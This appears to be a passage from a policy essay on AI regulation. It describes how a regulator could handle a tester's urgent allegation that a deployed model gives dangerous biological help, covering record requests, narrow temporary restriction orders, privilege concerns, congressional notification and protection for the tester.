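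A company that suspects a leak may hurry to disclose the problem itself. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, no government body could use information from a developer's report to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. The Act would make exceptions for dealing with a risk to public safety and for liability that can be proved with independent information. The company could then argue that the regulator's case came from its report. The regulator could respond with its dated log, which shows that the tester's message and files arrived first.

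When the records arrive, the case team compares them with the public statement. If the records confirm the allegation, the regulator can order a correction and require working safeguards as a condition of keeping the model on sale. If they show that the tester misread the summary, the regulator closes the case and tells her why, as far as it can without disclosing the company's secrets.

### The urgent route

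A submission takes the urgent route if the model is already available, the alleged help could contribute to mass deaths, and the tester knows of no safeguard that reliably blocks that help. Her message meets all three conditions. The intake officer calls the biologist, who reads the message and agrees that the claim is plausible. Within 24 hours of her message, the regulator sends the company the request for records and gives it 48 hours to answer.

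Nobody needs to have opened a file by that point, so the company cannot argue that its lawyers' emails shaped the request, even if the filter team later finds that all three are privileged.

A false or malicious message could also trigger this route. That is tolerable for a request, which creates some work for the company, but not for an order to restrict a model that many people use. Before issuing such an order, the regulator should have a biologist read the test summary and enough transcripts to confirm that the danger looks real. The order should be as narrow as possible. It might, for example, require the company to block detailed biological questions for seven days while the specialists finish their work, then lapse unless a senior official renews it.

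Some fixes can be quick. When Anthropic learned that a few contractors had gained unauthorised access to its models, it shut them out within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web. Adding a new safeguard to a model with millions of users is harder, so seven days may not always be enough.

Lawmakers should also hear about an urgent case quickly. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Secretary of Commerce to inform congressional leaders within 48 hours after a developer reports an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The regulator could adopt the same deadline and send them only the sanitised account, not the transcripts.

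The urgent route is riskier for the tester. The regulator can still send its request for records to several companies, but if it orders one company to restrict a model, that company will know the regulator has specific information. The regulator should warn the tester before it issues the order and help her find a lawyer. It should not wait for her consent if the delay could lead to deaths.
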